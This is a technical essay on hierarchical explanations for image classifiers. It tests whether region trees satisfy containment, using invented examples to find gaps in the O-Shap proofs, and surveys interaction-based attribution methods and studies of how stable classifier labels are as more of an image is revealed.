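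A region tree doesn't prove that a region containing a positive region must also be positive. Whether a classifier that responds to a dog's face also responds to the face with a cat beside it depends on the classifier, not on the meaning of "dog". The two regions are different inputs, so both decisions may be reasonable. If the classifier has to choose one class, "dog" is a good answer for the face, and "cat" may be a good answer for a larger region that is mostly cat.

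Competition between classes can make containment fail even when the evidence for the dog stays the same. Many classifiers use the softmax function to convert raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. With two classes and raw scores of 3 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 0.95. If a larger region also uncovers a cat, raising the "cat" score to 4 and leaving the "dog" score at 3, the probability of "dog" drops to 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5 on the probability, the smaller region is positive for "dog" but the larger one is not. Zhou and colleagues do not specify which kind of score their threshold applies to.

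In the body-part hierarchy that Li and colleagues use, a pixel on the head is also a pixel on the upper body and the full body, so the label becomes more general as the area grows. This resembles a region tree, but the labels change from level to level. Park and colleagues likewise match small segments, such as a wing or a beak, with the name of a species and larger segments with "bird". O-Shap instead requires a larger region to keep the label of the smaller region it contains. An entire person would then be labelled "head", which makes sense only if the label means "contains a head". Sharma and colleagues define their labels that way, but an ordinary image classifier has no such definition built in.

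### How O-Shap builds its tree

O-Shap's first step is Canny edge detection, a standard algorithm from 1986. It smooths the image, measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, and thins the strongest changes to narrow lines. It then applies two thresholds, which O-Shap sets at the 75th and 90th percentiles. Changes above the upper threshold count as edges, and changes between the two count only if they connect to an edge. O-Shap thickens the lines slightly to close gaps and treats each enclosed area as a segment.

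The second step builds larger regions out of these segments. O-Shap computes the masked score f(G) of each segment G and gives each pair of neighbouring segments the weight

w(eᵢⱼ) = |f(Gᵢ) − f(Gⱼ)|.

O-Shap merges segments with similar scores to form the next level. It scores the merged segments in the same way and repeats both steps until one segment covers the whole image, usually after four or five levels.

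For the invented image, this procedure produces the object tree if all four segments touch. The dog's face and body both score 0.8, so they merge first. Of the three remaining regions, the grass at 0 and the cat at −0.4 are the most similar, so they merge next. The last merge joins the dog to the combined grass and cat region.

At a threshold of 0.5, the object tree satisfies containment and the grid tree fails at {1,4}, so grouping by masked score does produce the more consistent tree here. But the object tree doesn't satisfy the stricter inequality between scores, because the dog {1,2} scores 0.8 and the whole image scores 0.7. At a threshold of 0.75, the object tree would violate containment at the root.

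### Proposition 4 applies to every tree

Zhou and colleagues support their construction with two propositions. In Proposition 4, they state that axis-aligned segmentation does not guarantee containment. They argue that one rectangle may contain a dog's face while the larger rectangle around it includes clutter that dilutes the evidence and makes the classifier's decision negative. The conclusion is correct, and the grid tree is an example.

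But the argument also holds for regions that aren't rectangles. The root of every region tree is the whole image, including all the clutter. If the whole image is negative and any region in the tree is positive, then somewhere on the path between them a negative parent must have a positive child, whichever intermediate regions are chosen.

The problem appears if the cat in the example lowers the score by 0.7 instead of 0.4. The whole image then scores 0.4 and is negative for "dog". O-Shap's procedure still produces the object tree, which now violates containment at the root. Every other tree with the same four leaves also has a violation, because the dog's face is a positive leaf in all of them.

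This objection matters more when someone asks why a classifier rejected a class than when they ask why it chose its top class, since the whole image is usually positive for the top class. A region that looks strongly like the rejected class may be the most useful part of the answer, and any tree that includes it will contain a violation.

### The gaps in Proposition 5

Proposition 5 states that O-Shap's construction always satisfies containment. The proof begins with a positive segment, which scores at least τ. O-Shap merges it only with segments whose scores differ from its own by at most a small amount ε, so each of the others scores at least τ − ε. Zhou and colleagues take the merged region's score to be approximately the average of its segments' scores, and this average is also at least τ − ε. They conclude that if ε is small enough, the merged region scores above some positive number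 τ′ and is therefore positive.

The averaging step has no justification. The merged region's score comes from a new run of the classifier with all of its pixels visible, and nothing forces that score to equal the average of the earlier ones. In the original example, the two differ for five of the six merges:

| Merged region | Average of the two parts | Actual masked score |
|---|---|---|
| dog (object tree) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
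| grass and cat (object tree) | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| whole image (object tree) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| face and cat (grid tree) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| body and grass (grid tree) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| whole image (grid tree) | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Averaging gives the whole image two different scores, 0.2 and 0.6, although the classifier has only one response to it. In the object tree, the average falls below the threshold, so it wrongly predicts a violation at the root.

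Bi and Kwok can use an average for their supernodes because they define a supernode's value that way. The value helps their algorithm select labels, and no classifier scores a supernode. Applying the average to image regions also conflicts with another part of the O-Shap paper. When Zhou and colleagues argue for treating pixels as groups, they say that a network may respond to a group as a whole even if no individual pixel in it has an effect. That would be impossible if a region's score were the average of its parts' scores.

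Averaging is no safer when the scores are similar. Suppose someone cuts a picture of a bicycle down the middle, leaving one wheel in each half, and a classifier responds to each half as it would to a unicycle. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Region | Score for "unicycle" | Score for "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| front half | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| rear half | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| whole picture | 0.1 | 0.9 |

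For "unicycle", both halves score 0.7, so ε is zero and O-Shap would merge them at the first opportunity. Their average is therefore 0.7, but the merged region scores 0.1. Both children are positive and their parent is negative, so Proposition 5 does not hold for all classifiers.

Even if averaging were accurate, it would give containment little support. An average is lower than the highest value in it, unless all the values are equal. Whenever O-Shap merged segments with different scores, the highest-scoring one would outscore the merged region, and the inequality of Li and colleagues would fail. The proof allows for this by replacing τ with a lower threshold τ′, but a region that scores between the two is negative under the original definition. The shortfall can also grow, because each merge may lower the guaranteed score by another ε. With τ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and four rounds of merging, the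 proof would guarantee a score of only 0.1 at the top.

Zhou and colleagues say that the stopping criterion keeps ε small, but merging stops only when one segment covers the whole image, so the last regions have to merge however different they are. In the object tree, these are the dog at 0.8 and its surroundings at −0.4. The better a tree separates an object from its background, the larger this final difference is likely to be, so the proof is weakest for the trees that Zhou and colleagues want. Stopping earlier would limit ε but leave several separate regions at the top, with no guarantee about how they relate to the whole image.

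A single merge can also join segments that are less similar than any two neighbours in it, because O-Shap compares only neighbours. Three segments in a row with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 differ by 0.1 at each border, but the outer two differ by 0.2.

The formula for choosing merges has a simpler problem. At each level, O-Shap is to minimise

Σ w(eᵢⱼ) · 𝟙[Gᵢ and Gⱼ merge],

where the last factor is 1 for a pair that merges and 0 for any other pair. No weight is negative, so the sum can never be lower than zero, and merging nothing makes it zero. Taken literally, the formula never gives a reason to merge anything, and it counts against joining segments whose scores differ. A working program needs an additional rule, such as a fixed number of regions per level or a maximum difference for merging. This would be easy to add, but the published algorithm includes no such rule, and without one nobody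 can calculate the ε on which the proof depends.

A more direct approach would be to run the classifier on each candidate union before accepting it, and prefer unions that keep positive regions positive. This would require one run per candidate and would still fail whenever the whole image is negative. It would also select the tree for having few violations, so we could learn little about the classifier from how few there were.

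O-Shap's trees may still have fewer violations than grids in practice, but its published experiments measure heatmap quality and do not count violations. Zhou and colleagues also call containment a necessary condition for a valid hierarchy, but the Owen value doesn't need it, because its formula contains no threshold. Containment can be necessary only in the sense that readers may misunderstand a tree without it.

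### The converse requirement

The converse requirement is that a positive parent must have at least one positive child. Containment neither implies this nor rules it out.

Li, Wang and Yang (2023), in *LOGICSEG*, apply both requirements to class labels. Their composition rule is the T-property. Their decomposition rule states that if a class is true, at least one of its subclasses is true. *Logic-induced Diagnostic Reasoning for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses the same two rules. The rules are not equivalent. Li, Wang and Yang give the example that every bed is furniture, but a piece of furniture need not be a bed.

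For labels, the converse holds only if the list of subclasses is complete. In a tree whose only kinds of furniture are beds, chairs and tables, a correctly classified wardrobe breaks the decomposition rule. The T-property doesn't require a complete list. Bi and Kwok impose only the T-property, so their method can give a gene a general function without choosing any of the specific ones below it.

The children in a region tree always cover the whole parent, but a positive parent can still have no positive child when a positive decision requires two parts together. For the class "bicycle", each half of the picture scores 0.1 and the whole scores 0.9, so only the whole is positive. A search that starts with the whole image and follows only positive regions would stop there, without finding a smaller region to show the user. The invented dog image avoids this problem at a threshold of 0.5 because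 the face or the body is enough for a positive decision in either tree.

The same cut therefore violates containment for "unicycle" and its converse for "bicycle". For both labels, the two halves have identical scores, so they perfectly meet O-Shap's criterion for merging.

The averaging step in Proposition 5 would prove the converse more simply than it proves containment, because if the average of several scores is at least τ, at least one of them must be at least τ, and no second threshold is needed. But the bicycle's halves average 0.1 while the whole scores 0.9, so averaging fails here too.

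If a classifier satisfied both requirements, a parent would be positive exactly when at least one of its children was. Sharma and colleagues define their region labels so that this is always true. If it were true of a classifier, its decisions on the smallest segments would determine its decision on every larger region, up to the whole image. Running the classifier on the larger regions could still show how high their scores are, but it would add no information about which of them are positive.

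## The view that a parent may differ from its children

In the last example, each half of the picture scores 0.1 for "bicycle" and the whole scores 0.9. An explanation with additive consistency would divide the 0.9 between the halves and hide how low each half scores alone. On a third view, the explanation should score each region separately and report all three scores unchanged. A gap between the parent's score and its children's scores then shows that the children affect the classifier jointly.

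*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) gives an example from language, a network that judges whether a phrase is positive or negative. It rates "very good" as very positive and "not very good" as negative. Both ratings are right, even though the second phrase contains the first. An explanation that required the parent phrase to be positive would misrepresent the network's output, and one that only divided the final score among the three words would not show where the meaning changed from positive to negative.

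### Redundancy and synergy between siblings

Suppose a region T has two children, A and B. With masked scores, the gap is

v(T) − v(A) − v(B).

It is zero if the children contribute independently. A positive gap means that they achieve more together than apart (synergy), and the bicycle's halves have a gap of +0.7. A negative gap usually means that their evidence overlaps (redundancy). For the invented image with the dog, the grass and the cat, the two trees have these gaps:

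| Tree | Parent | Children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | dog | face; body | −0.8 |
| object | grass and cat | grass; cat | 0 |
| object | whole image | dog; grass and cat | +0.3 |
| grid | face and cat | face; cat | 0 |
| grid | body and grass | body; grass | 0 |
| grid | whole image | face and cat; body and grass | −0.5 |

In the object tree, the gaps recover two of the classifier's rules, the overlap between face and body and the bonus for a complete dog on grass. Both rules involve segments from different halves of the grid tree, so in that tree they appear only at the root, combined into a single gap of −0.5. The choice of tree affects only where the gaps appear, not their sum. For every tree with these four leaves, the sum is −0.5, the difference between the score of the whole image and the total of the four segments' scores.

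In the region with the face and the cat, the face adds 0.8, the cat subtracts 0.4, and neither changes the other's effect, so the gap is zero. The region still violates containment at a threshold of 0.5. A containment violation therefore doesn't prove that the parts interact, because counterevidence alone can cause one.

Redundancy alone does not explain every negative gap. For "unicycle", the two halves score 0.7 each and the whole scores 0.1, a gap of −1.3. If the halves only repeated the same evidence, the whole would still score 0.7, so the second wheel must also lower the score.

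The sign of the gap also depends on the scoring rule. The dog's masked score is 0.8 below its parts' total, but its deletion score is 0.5 above theirs (1.1 against 0.3 for each part). The gaps differ in size because the deletion scores also include the bonus. A reader can interpret a gap only if the explanation specifies the scoring rule.

### Methods that score groups directly

Singh and colleagues present their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), as the first to explain a neural network's individual predictions with a hierarchy. ACD scores a region without hiding any pixels. At each layer of the network, it splits every unit's activity into a part β that comes from the region and a part γ that comes from everything else. The region's score is the β that reaches the output, and calculating it takes about as much computation as running the network once.

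Layers that only multiply and add can process the two parts separately. A ReLU passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. If β is the region's part of the input, the region is assigned ReLU(β), and the rest of the image is assigned the remainder of the unit's actual output. This step allows parents and children to differ. For example, if a ReLU receives 2 from region A and −3 from region B, A scores 2 and B scores 0. Their union also scores 0, because the combined input is −1.

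ACD also uses these scores to build its tree. It starts with the highest-scoring pieces of the image and ranks every possible extension by how much it would raise the existing patch's score, whereas O-Shap joins regions with similar scores. Singh and colleagues call this increase an interaction score, but it includes what the new piece contributes by itself, so scores would increase even for a classifier without any interactions.

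Their main image example is a hockey photograph that VGG-16 labels "puck". ACD found separate patches on the puck and on a player's skates. The score for "puck" stood out from those for the other leading classes only when these two patches merged. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to treat skates as strong supporting evidence for a puck, which could cause mistakes outside the dataset. A heatmap could have highlighted both objects without showing that the network needed them together. This is only one photograph, though, and the researchers describe such uses as anecdotal.

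In a study of ACD, eleven graduate students had to pick the more accurate of two networks using explanations of the networks' predictions. For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the weaker network was a copy of VGG-16 with 0.8% of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%. The students beat chance on these photographs with only ACD out of four methods, but its lead over the other methods was statistically weak (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). They also ranked ACD highest for how much it made them trust the network, with an average of 3.5 out of 4. That difference was significant, but trust is a poor guide to whether the region scores are correct.

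A further test suggests that the choice of group score matters greatly. Singh and colleagues altered handwritten digits with five adversarial attacks, which make small changes designed to fool a network. They then compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after each attack. With contextual decomposition scores, the average correlation between the two orders was 0.59 to 0.76, depending on the attack. It was only 0.13 to 0.26 when the same merging procedure used deletion scores.

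*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses a simpler group score. Its method, Archipelago, takes the model's score with everything outside the group replaced by a neutral baseline, then subtracts the score of the baseline alone. A group's attribution is therefore the same as its masked score v(S).

They distinguish this number from the strength of an interaction. Two negative words such as "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction, because the second adds little once the first is present. A method that reports the interaction as the pair's attribution would therefore give two negative words a positive score. The dog example has the reverse problem, since the region scores +0.8 but its gap is −0.8. A method can therefore report the gap alongside a region's score, but not in place of it.

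Archipelago finds its groups by testing every pair of segments in two contexts, once with all other segments hidden and once with all of them visible. Apart from a scaling factor, a pair's strength is the average of the two squared gaps. The dog's face and body have gaps of −0.8 and −0.5, so their strength is 0.445. The grass has a strength of 0.045 with either part of the dog, and the cat has a strength of zero with every other segment. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs, which produces two groups: the dog with the grass (1.1) and the cat (−0.4).

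These scores sum to 0.7, the score of the whole image. Tsang and colleagues prove that the scores of disjoint groups always sum to the whole image's score if the method has found all the interactions. But if the cut-off for a pair's strength were 0.1, Archipelago would miss the grass's role and score the dog 0.8, the grass 0 and the cat −0.4, which sum to only 0.4. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) lists contextual decomposition as lacking this completeness property.

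Testing only two contexts keeps the number of runs proportional to the square of the number of segments, but the method must assume that real content and filler do not interact in complicated ways. Tsang and colleagues defend this assumption for text, where a blank word means little. The assumption is less obvious for images, because a filled-in patch can have its own edges and shape. On images, they compared the method with human annotations and report that its explanations were more interpretable than those of competing methods. They also applied it to a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

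A recent successor allows gaps in only one direction. Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) object in *H-Sets* that methods restricted to superpixels are too coarse. Their method starts with an important pixel and uses second derivatives of the classifier's score to find other pixels that interact with it, preferably within the same segment. It forms five such sets per image, and the researchers report sparser and more faithful heatmaps than those from earlier interaction methods.

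The axioms of Mehrotra and colleagues require a set to score at least as much as any of its subsets, and at least as much as the sum of any two disjoint subsets' scores. Containment then holds at every threshold, but the scores cannot show redundancy, because a dog whose face and body score 0.8 each would have to score at least 1.6. The method also takes the absolute value of each change in the classifier's output, so it cannot mark the cat as evidence against "dog". The containment guarantee depends on summing over all subsets of a set. In practice, the method samples 50 to 100 of them, and with a fixed sample size a larger set can score lower than a smaller one inside it.

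### AND and OR interactions

The methods described so far allow a gap between parent and children but don't explain where it comes from. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, trace it to individual interactions. They begin with the conflict in which the dog has a Shapley value of 0.95 as a single unit, but the values of its parts sum to 1.0. The same conflict occurs in language models, where the value of the word "raining" generally differs from the sum of the values of its tokens, "rain" and "-ing".

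Their analysis breaks the classifier's score into two kinds of effects. An AND interaction among the segments in S contributes its effect only if all of them are visible. An OR interaction contributes its effect if at least one of them is visible. The definitions are

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v_and(L),

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v_or(N∖L),

where L runs over all subsets of S. The functions v_and and v_or are two parts of the masked score that sum to v. For two segments, the first formula is simply the sibling gap. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, explain the second as an AND interaction with presence and absence exchanged, because an OR effect disappears only when every member is absent.

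The classifier doesn't determine how v is divided between the two parts. With AND interactions alone, the example needs five: 0.8 for the face, 0.8 for the body, −0.8 for the pair, 0.3 for the dog with the grass, and −0.4 for the cat. With OR interactions as well, it needs only three, which match the rules that defined the classifier: an OR of 0.8 between face and body, an AND of 0.3 among face, body and grass, and −0.4 for the cat.

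Zheng and colleagues choose the division that minimises the total absolute size of all interactions. The total is 3.1 for the first description and 1.5 for the second. No description can have a total below 1.5, because the masked score ranges from −0.4 to 1.1.

Such a description helps a reader only if a few interactions account for most of the score. Zhou, Tang and colleagues studied sets of ten stones in a Go-playing network and found that 80–85% of the interactions had negligible effects. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for photographs, which are very different inputs from Go positions.

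The Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members. When segments are added in random order, an AND effect appears with the last member and an OR effect with the first. Each member is equally likely to be last or first, so each receives an equal share on average. The dog's face gets half of 0.8 and a third of 0.3, which gives 0.5, as before.

### An attribution for a group of segments

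From this result, Zheng and colleagues derive an attribution for a group S. It takes only the interactions that contain every member of S, and gives the group a share for each member:

A(S) = Σ (|S|/|T|) · [I_and(T) + I_or(T)], summed over all T that contain S.

If an interaction has five members and the group has two, the group receives two fifths. The sum of the members' Shapley values then splits into two parts,

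Σ φᵢ = A(S) + Σ (|T∩S|/|T|) · [I_and(T) + I_or(T)],

where the sum on the left runs over the members i of S and the last sum runs over every T that contains some members of S but not all. The first part is what the members earn through interactions that involve the whole group, and the second is the conflict. The table shows both parts for the example, along with Q, a measure of how far the classifier treats a region as a unit, explained below.

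| Region | Content | Sum of Shapley values | Shared part A(S) | Conflict | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | dog | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| {3,4} | grass and cat | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| {1,4} | face and cat | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| {2,3} | body and grass | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| {1,2,3,4} | whole image | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The dog counts as a perfect unit because every interaction that involves its face also involves its body. No interaction includes both the face and the cat, so the region that combines them has a shared part of zero. The region's conflict of 0.1 is small only because the face's 0.5 and the cat's −0.4 nearly cancel.

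This is more informative than the sums alone about which segments belong together, but it has serious drawbacks as a score for the regions of a tree. The whole image gets zero, although the classifier gives it 0.7, because no interaction includes all four segments. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a single member with no effect on the classifier reduces the whole group's attribution to zero. Large regions of a photograph almost always contain something irrelevant, so the scores would tend to fall to zero towards the root.

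The term "conflict" also covers more than interactions. If a classifier added a fixed amount for each visible segment, without interactions, every parent's masked score would equal the sum of its children's scores. Yet A(S) would be zero for every group of two or more segments, and the entire sum would count as conflict. The formula measures whether a classifier uses a group as a unit, not whether the parent and its children disagree.

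The result also depends on the choice between AND and OR. With the five AND interactions, the dog's attribution would be −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 instead of 1.0, even though the masked scores and all the Shapley values stay the same. Minimising the total gives the sensible answer here, but with a real network the fit is approximate, and a region's sign could depend on how good the fit is.

### Measuring whether a group is a faithful unit

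Three measures compare the shared part with the rest. Zheng and colleagues define R(i) for a single member as

R(i) = |A(S)/|S|| / (|A(S)/|S|| + |φᵢ − A(S)/|S||).

It is close to 1 if the member's Shapley value comes mostly from interactions that contain the whole group. R′(i) makes the same comparison using the absolute value of each interaction, so that opposite effects cannot cancel. Q(S) does this for the whole group.

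In the grid tree's region with the dog's body and the grass, R is 1 for the grass but only 0.2 for the body. The grass affects the classifier only through the bonus, which requires the body, whereas the body acts mostly in combination with the face, which is outside the region. The region's Q is 0.33. The object tree doesn't score perfectly either, because its region of grass and cat has a Q of zero. The tree groups these two segments only because neither is part of the dog.

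The first experiment used functions with known interactions. The researchers trained networks to reproduce 20 such functions and calculated the measures for three types of group:

| Group | R | R′ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inside an interaction as a whole | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Sometimes whole, sometimes split | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Always split | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The measures recover the correct grouping on functions for which it is known. These functions contained only AND interactions, however, so the experiment did not test whether the method identifies redundancy correctly. The researchers also checked their decomposition of the Shapley value on trained networks and found errors below one in a million. Since the decomposition is an algebraic identity, this check confirms the computation but provides little information about the networks.

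For images, Zheng and colleagues trained VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They divided each image into 8×8 regions and selected ten by hand, some of them neighbours that formed a recognisable part and others chosen at random. They did not use all the regions because even ten have 1,024 possible combinations. They compared groups that a person would recognise with random groups. For example, three regions that covered a horse's head had high values on all three measures, while random groups had low ones.

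The researchers present these values for individual images, without an average over a test set, so the size and reliability of the difference remain unclear. The comparison is also confounded because the recognisable groups consisted of neighbouring regions and the random groups generally did not, so the networks may simply combine nearby regions. Since regions in a tree are usually connected, the relevant test would compare connected regions that follow an object with connected regions that cut across one.

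Their text experiment comes closer to this. In BERT, a widely used language model, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743. The words "rivaling blair", which are also adjacent but split the film title "Blair Witch", had a Q of 0.425. The difference is in the expected direction, but 0.425 is far above the near-zero values that meaningless groups had in the experiment with known functions.

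### The reply from the additive side

A supporter of additive consistency can reply that the conflict disappears once the tree is fixed. Zheng and colleagues point out that the Shapley value and the related Banzhaf value give different answers under different partitions, but they do not consider the Owen value, which gives the dog 0.95 whether or not the explanation divides it.

This is correct, but the Owen value achieves it by making the tree part of the calculation, so parents and children agree within each tree, but a region's value can differ between trees. In the object tree, the dog's face receives only 0.075 of the 0.3 bonus. In the grid tree, it is the only segment in its half of the image that takes part, so it keeps that half's full 0.15. Its value therefore rises from 0.475 to 0.55, although the classifier hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues started from the observation that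 no partition is universally accepted, and the Owen value doesn't supply one.

An explanation could show both numbers with little extra computation, because the recursion that calculates Owen values already runs the classifier on each parent and each child alone. The gap is therefore available for every split the recursion completes. A reader of the grid tree would then see 0.15 and 0.55 for the two halves along with a gap of −0.5, a warning that the cut separates evidence the classifier uses jointly. The object tree would also show a gap of +0.3 at the root, because the classifier combines the dog with the grass. That gap would be zero only if the first cut separated the cat from everything else, which neither tree does.

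## Whether image classifiers keep their decision when a region grows

Containment consistency assumes that a classifier that accepts a region will still accept it when more of the image becomes visible. Real classifiers don't always do this. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a Vision Transformer, a common type of image network, labels a photograph "goldfish" and keeps that label when only the most important quarter of the image is visible. Uncovering one more patch of 28×28 pixels, less than 2% of the image, changes the label to "axolotl".

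One example proves that such reversals exist. Their importance for region trees depends on how common they are and whether they come from the image's content or from the filler that hides the rest of the image.

### Stability

Xue and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of patches and call it stable if the classifier gives the same top class to every larger set that contains it. The whole image is one of those larger sets, so a stable explanation must have the same top class as the whole image.

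If "positive" means that a class has the highest score, a stable region satisfies containment in every tree that includes it. An unstable region may satisfy it too, because a tree includes only a few of the larger regions that contain it. A leaf in a balanced binary tree with 64 leaves has six ancestors, while an explanation made of 16 of 64 patches is contained in about 280 trillion larger sets of patches.

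Stability requires a classifier to behave almost monotonically as patches appear, which Xue and colleagues consider especially hard to achieve with neural networks. This is less strict than requiring the masked score to be monotone, because scores may rise and fall as long as no other class scores higher. They also define two limited versions. Incremental stability with radius r requires the decision to hold when up to r patches are added to the explanation. Decremental stability requires it to hold when up to r patches outside the explanation are removed from the whole image. In a region tree, incremental stability is relevant to small regions that grow slightly, and decremental stability to regions near the root.

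### A guarantee from smoothing

Xue and colleagues obtain a guarantee by changing the classifier. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, makes copies of the input that each keep any given patch with probability λ, runs the classifier on every copy and averages the class probabilities. Uncovering a patch affects only the copies that keep it, which make up a share λ of the total, and changes a probability in each by at most 1. No averaged probability can therefore change by more than λ per patch. In the worst case, the leading class loses λ and the runner-up gains λ, so the top class is safe for up to

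r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

additional patches, where p₁ and p₂ are the averaged probabilities of the two leading classes. The same formula gives the decremental radius when p₁ and p₂ come from the whole image. By choosing the random masks in a structured way, the researchers can calculate the average exactly from 64 copies.

The radius is small compared with the steps in a region tree. The lead p₁ − p₂ cannot exceed 1, so with λ = ¼ the guarantee covers at most two patches. For it to cover merging a 16-patch region with a sibling of the same size, λ would have to be 1/32 or lower, and each copy of a 64-patch image would then show at most two patches on average. The proof does not require patches to be hidden independently, so one could hide whole segments together and count each as one unit. The guarantee would then cover adding a segment, but only for a classifier smoothed to fit that segmentation.

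The formula is also conservative. Xue and colleagues searched 250 images for changes that would alter the smoothed Vision Transformer's label, and the label often stayed the same even when up to half of the patches changed. A failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists, but it suggests that the label changes less often than the guarantee allows. On a larger set of 2,000 images, the certified decremental radii were larger than the incremental ones, because the classifier is more confident when more of the image is visible.

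All these results apply to the smoothed classifier, which can behave quite differently from the original. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, prove that smoothing multiplies an effect that requires k patches together by λᵏ, so it weakens joint effects more than individual ones. These joint effects are the AND interactions of the previous section. The table applies this result with λ = ½ to the earlier invented examples, treating each segment as one patch and setting all scores to 0 for an empty image.

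| Visible region | Class | Original score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog's face | dog | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| dog's face and cat | dog | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| half of the bicycle | unicycle | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| whole bicycle | unicycle | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| half of the bicycle | bicycle | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| whole bicycle | bicycle | 0.9 | 0.275 |

The reversal for "unicycle" disappears because it came from an interaction between the two halves. Smoothing removes this violation by making the classifier wrongly prefer "unicycle" to "bicycle" for the complete bicycle, since half of its copies show only one wheel. Adding the cat still halves the score for "dog", because the face and the cat act separately and smoothing shrinks both effects equally.

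Smoothing also reduces the accuracy of real networks. Xue and colleagues found a particularly large drop for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a smaller one for the Vision Transformer.

### How often added patches change the label

Jin and colleagues measure the original classifier instead. Their stability rate is the probability that the top class stays the same after up to r more patches become visible, with every possible addition equally likely. They estimate it by sampling additions and calculating the fraction that preserve the top class. With 150 samples, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true rate with at least 90% confidence, regardless of the classifier or image size.

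Jin and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and used the top 49 patches as the explanation. Some tests added 100 patches, more than half of the image. LIME and SHAP explanations were more stable than those from gradient-based methods, and all were more stable than random selections. The paper plots average stability rates as curves, and DebugML's post about the same work, *soft stability*, gives exact rates for individual images.

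For one image, the LIME explanation had a stability rate of 0.37 at r = 2 and the SHAP explanation had a rate of 0.76, although the two selections looked alike. With 147 hidden patches, there are 10,731 ways to uncover exactly two and 148 ways to uncover one or none, so a rate of 0.37 means that nearly two-thirds of the two-patch additions changed the label. Another explanation in the post has a rate of 0.953. In a third case, adding three patches changed the label from sea turtle to coral reef. The researchers chose these images as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such label changes are.

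The rates also measure something different from containment. Random patches are scattered across the image, while the sibling that a region gains in a tree is usually one connected piece. A connected piece is more likely to contain a whole second object but creates fewer artificial edges, so the rate for siblings could be higher or lower. The stability rate also compares the enlarged selection only with the original one, and neither has to receive the same label as the whole image, so a classifier that labelled every partly hidden photograph "crossword puzzle" would have a perfect stability rate.

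Mild smoothing, with λ of at least ½, generally raised the rates, most clearly for the two ResNets. Jin and colleagues' theoretical explanation has some gaps. Their proof counts interactions among the added patches but omits those between an added patch and one already visible, as when each shows one wheel of a bicycle. Including these interactions weakens the bound on the stability rate, though smoothing still improves the bound by the same factor. The proof also holds the distance to the decision boundary fixed, even though smoothing shrinks the scores.

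Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, provide indirect evidence from larger samples. They look for image regions sufficient for a ResNet-50 to keep its label. For each image in a calibration set, their method shows the model only the pixels with attributions above a threshold and records the highest threshold at which the model keeps its label. It then chooses one threshold that is at or below the recorded value for 95% of these images and applies it to new ones.

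A lower threshold keeps more pixels, so for about 95% of new images, the selected region should contain a smaller set that preserves the label. If adding pixels never changed the classifier's decision, the whole region would preserve the label too. The table gives the actual results for five of the six image collections, with attributions from FastSHAP, a network that estimates Shapley values in one step.

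| Collection | Label kept, single pixels | Average area | Label kept, superpixels | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 84.8% | 37% | 96.0% | 37% |
| Animals-10 | 86.9% | 30% | 93.0% | 24% |
| Dogs and Cats | 88.7% | 19% | 94.9% | 36% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 87.6% | 82% | 90.5% | 57% |
| Flowers-102 | 98.1% | almost 100% | 92.7% | 95% |

For single pixels on Imagenette, the result is about 10 percentage points below the target. So in at least one image in ten, a small set of pixels kept the label, a larger set around it lost the label, and the whole image had it again. Alkhatib and Lowry do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their calibration if the test images resemble the calibration images. The true share may be higher, because this estimate does not count labels that disappeared and returned before the common threshold.

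Superpixels did much better on Imagenette with the same visible area. They still fell 4.5 points short on the pet photographs, more than chance would explain, so reversals also occur when the added pieces are segments. The segments were added in order of importance, wherever they were in the image. A region tree adds the sibling regardless of its importance, which could make reversals more common.

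Both 2025 studies used ResNets or the standard Vision Transformer, so the rates may differ for newer networks.

### Reversals that come from the filler

The difference between scattered pixels and superpixels suggests that some reversals come from how the rest of the image is hidden. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use "missingness bias" for classifier errors caused by the filler. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer, on ImageNet photographs with some 16×16 patches removed.

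A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so the researchers blacked out the removed patches. A Vision Transformer turns each patch into a token, a unit of input that includes the patch's position, and can run on any subset of these tokens. For ViT-S, the researchers could therefore leave out the removed patches instead of blacking them out.

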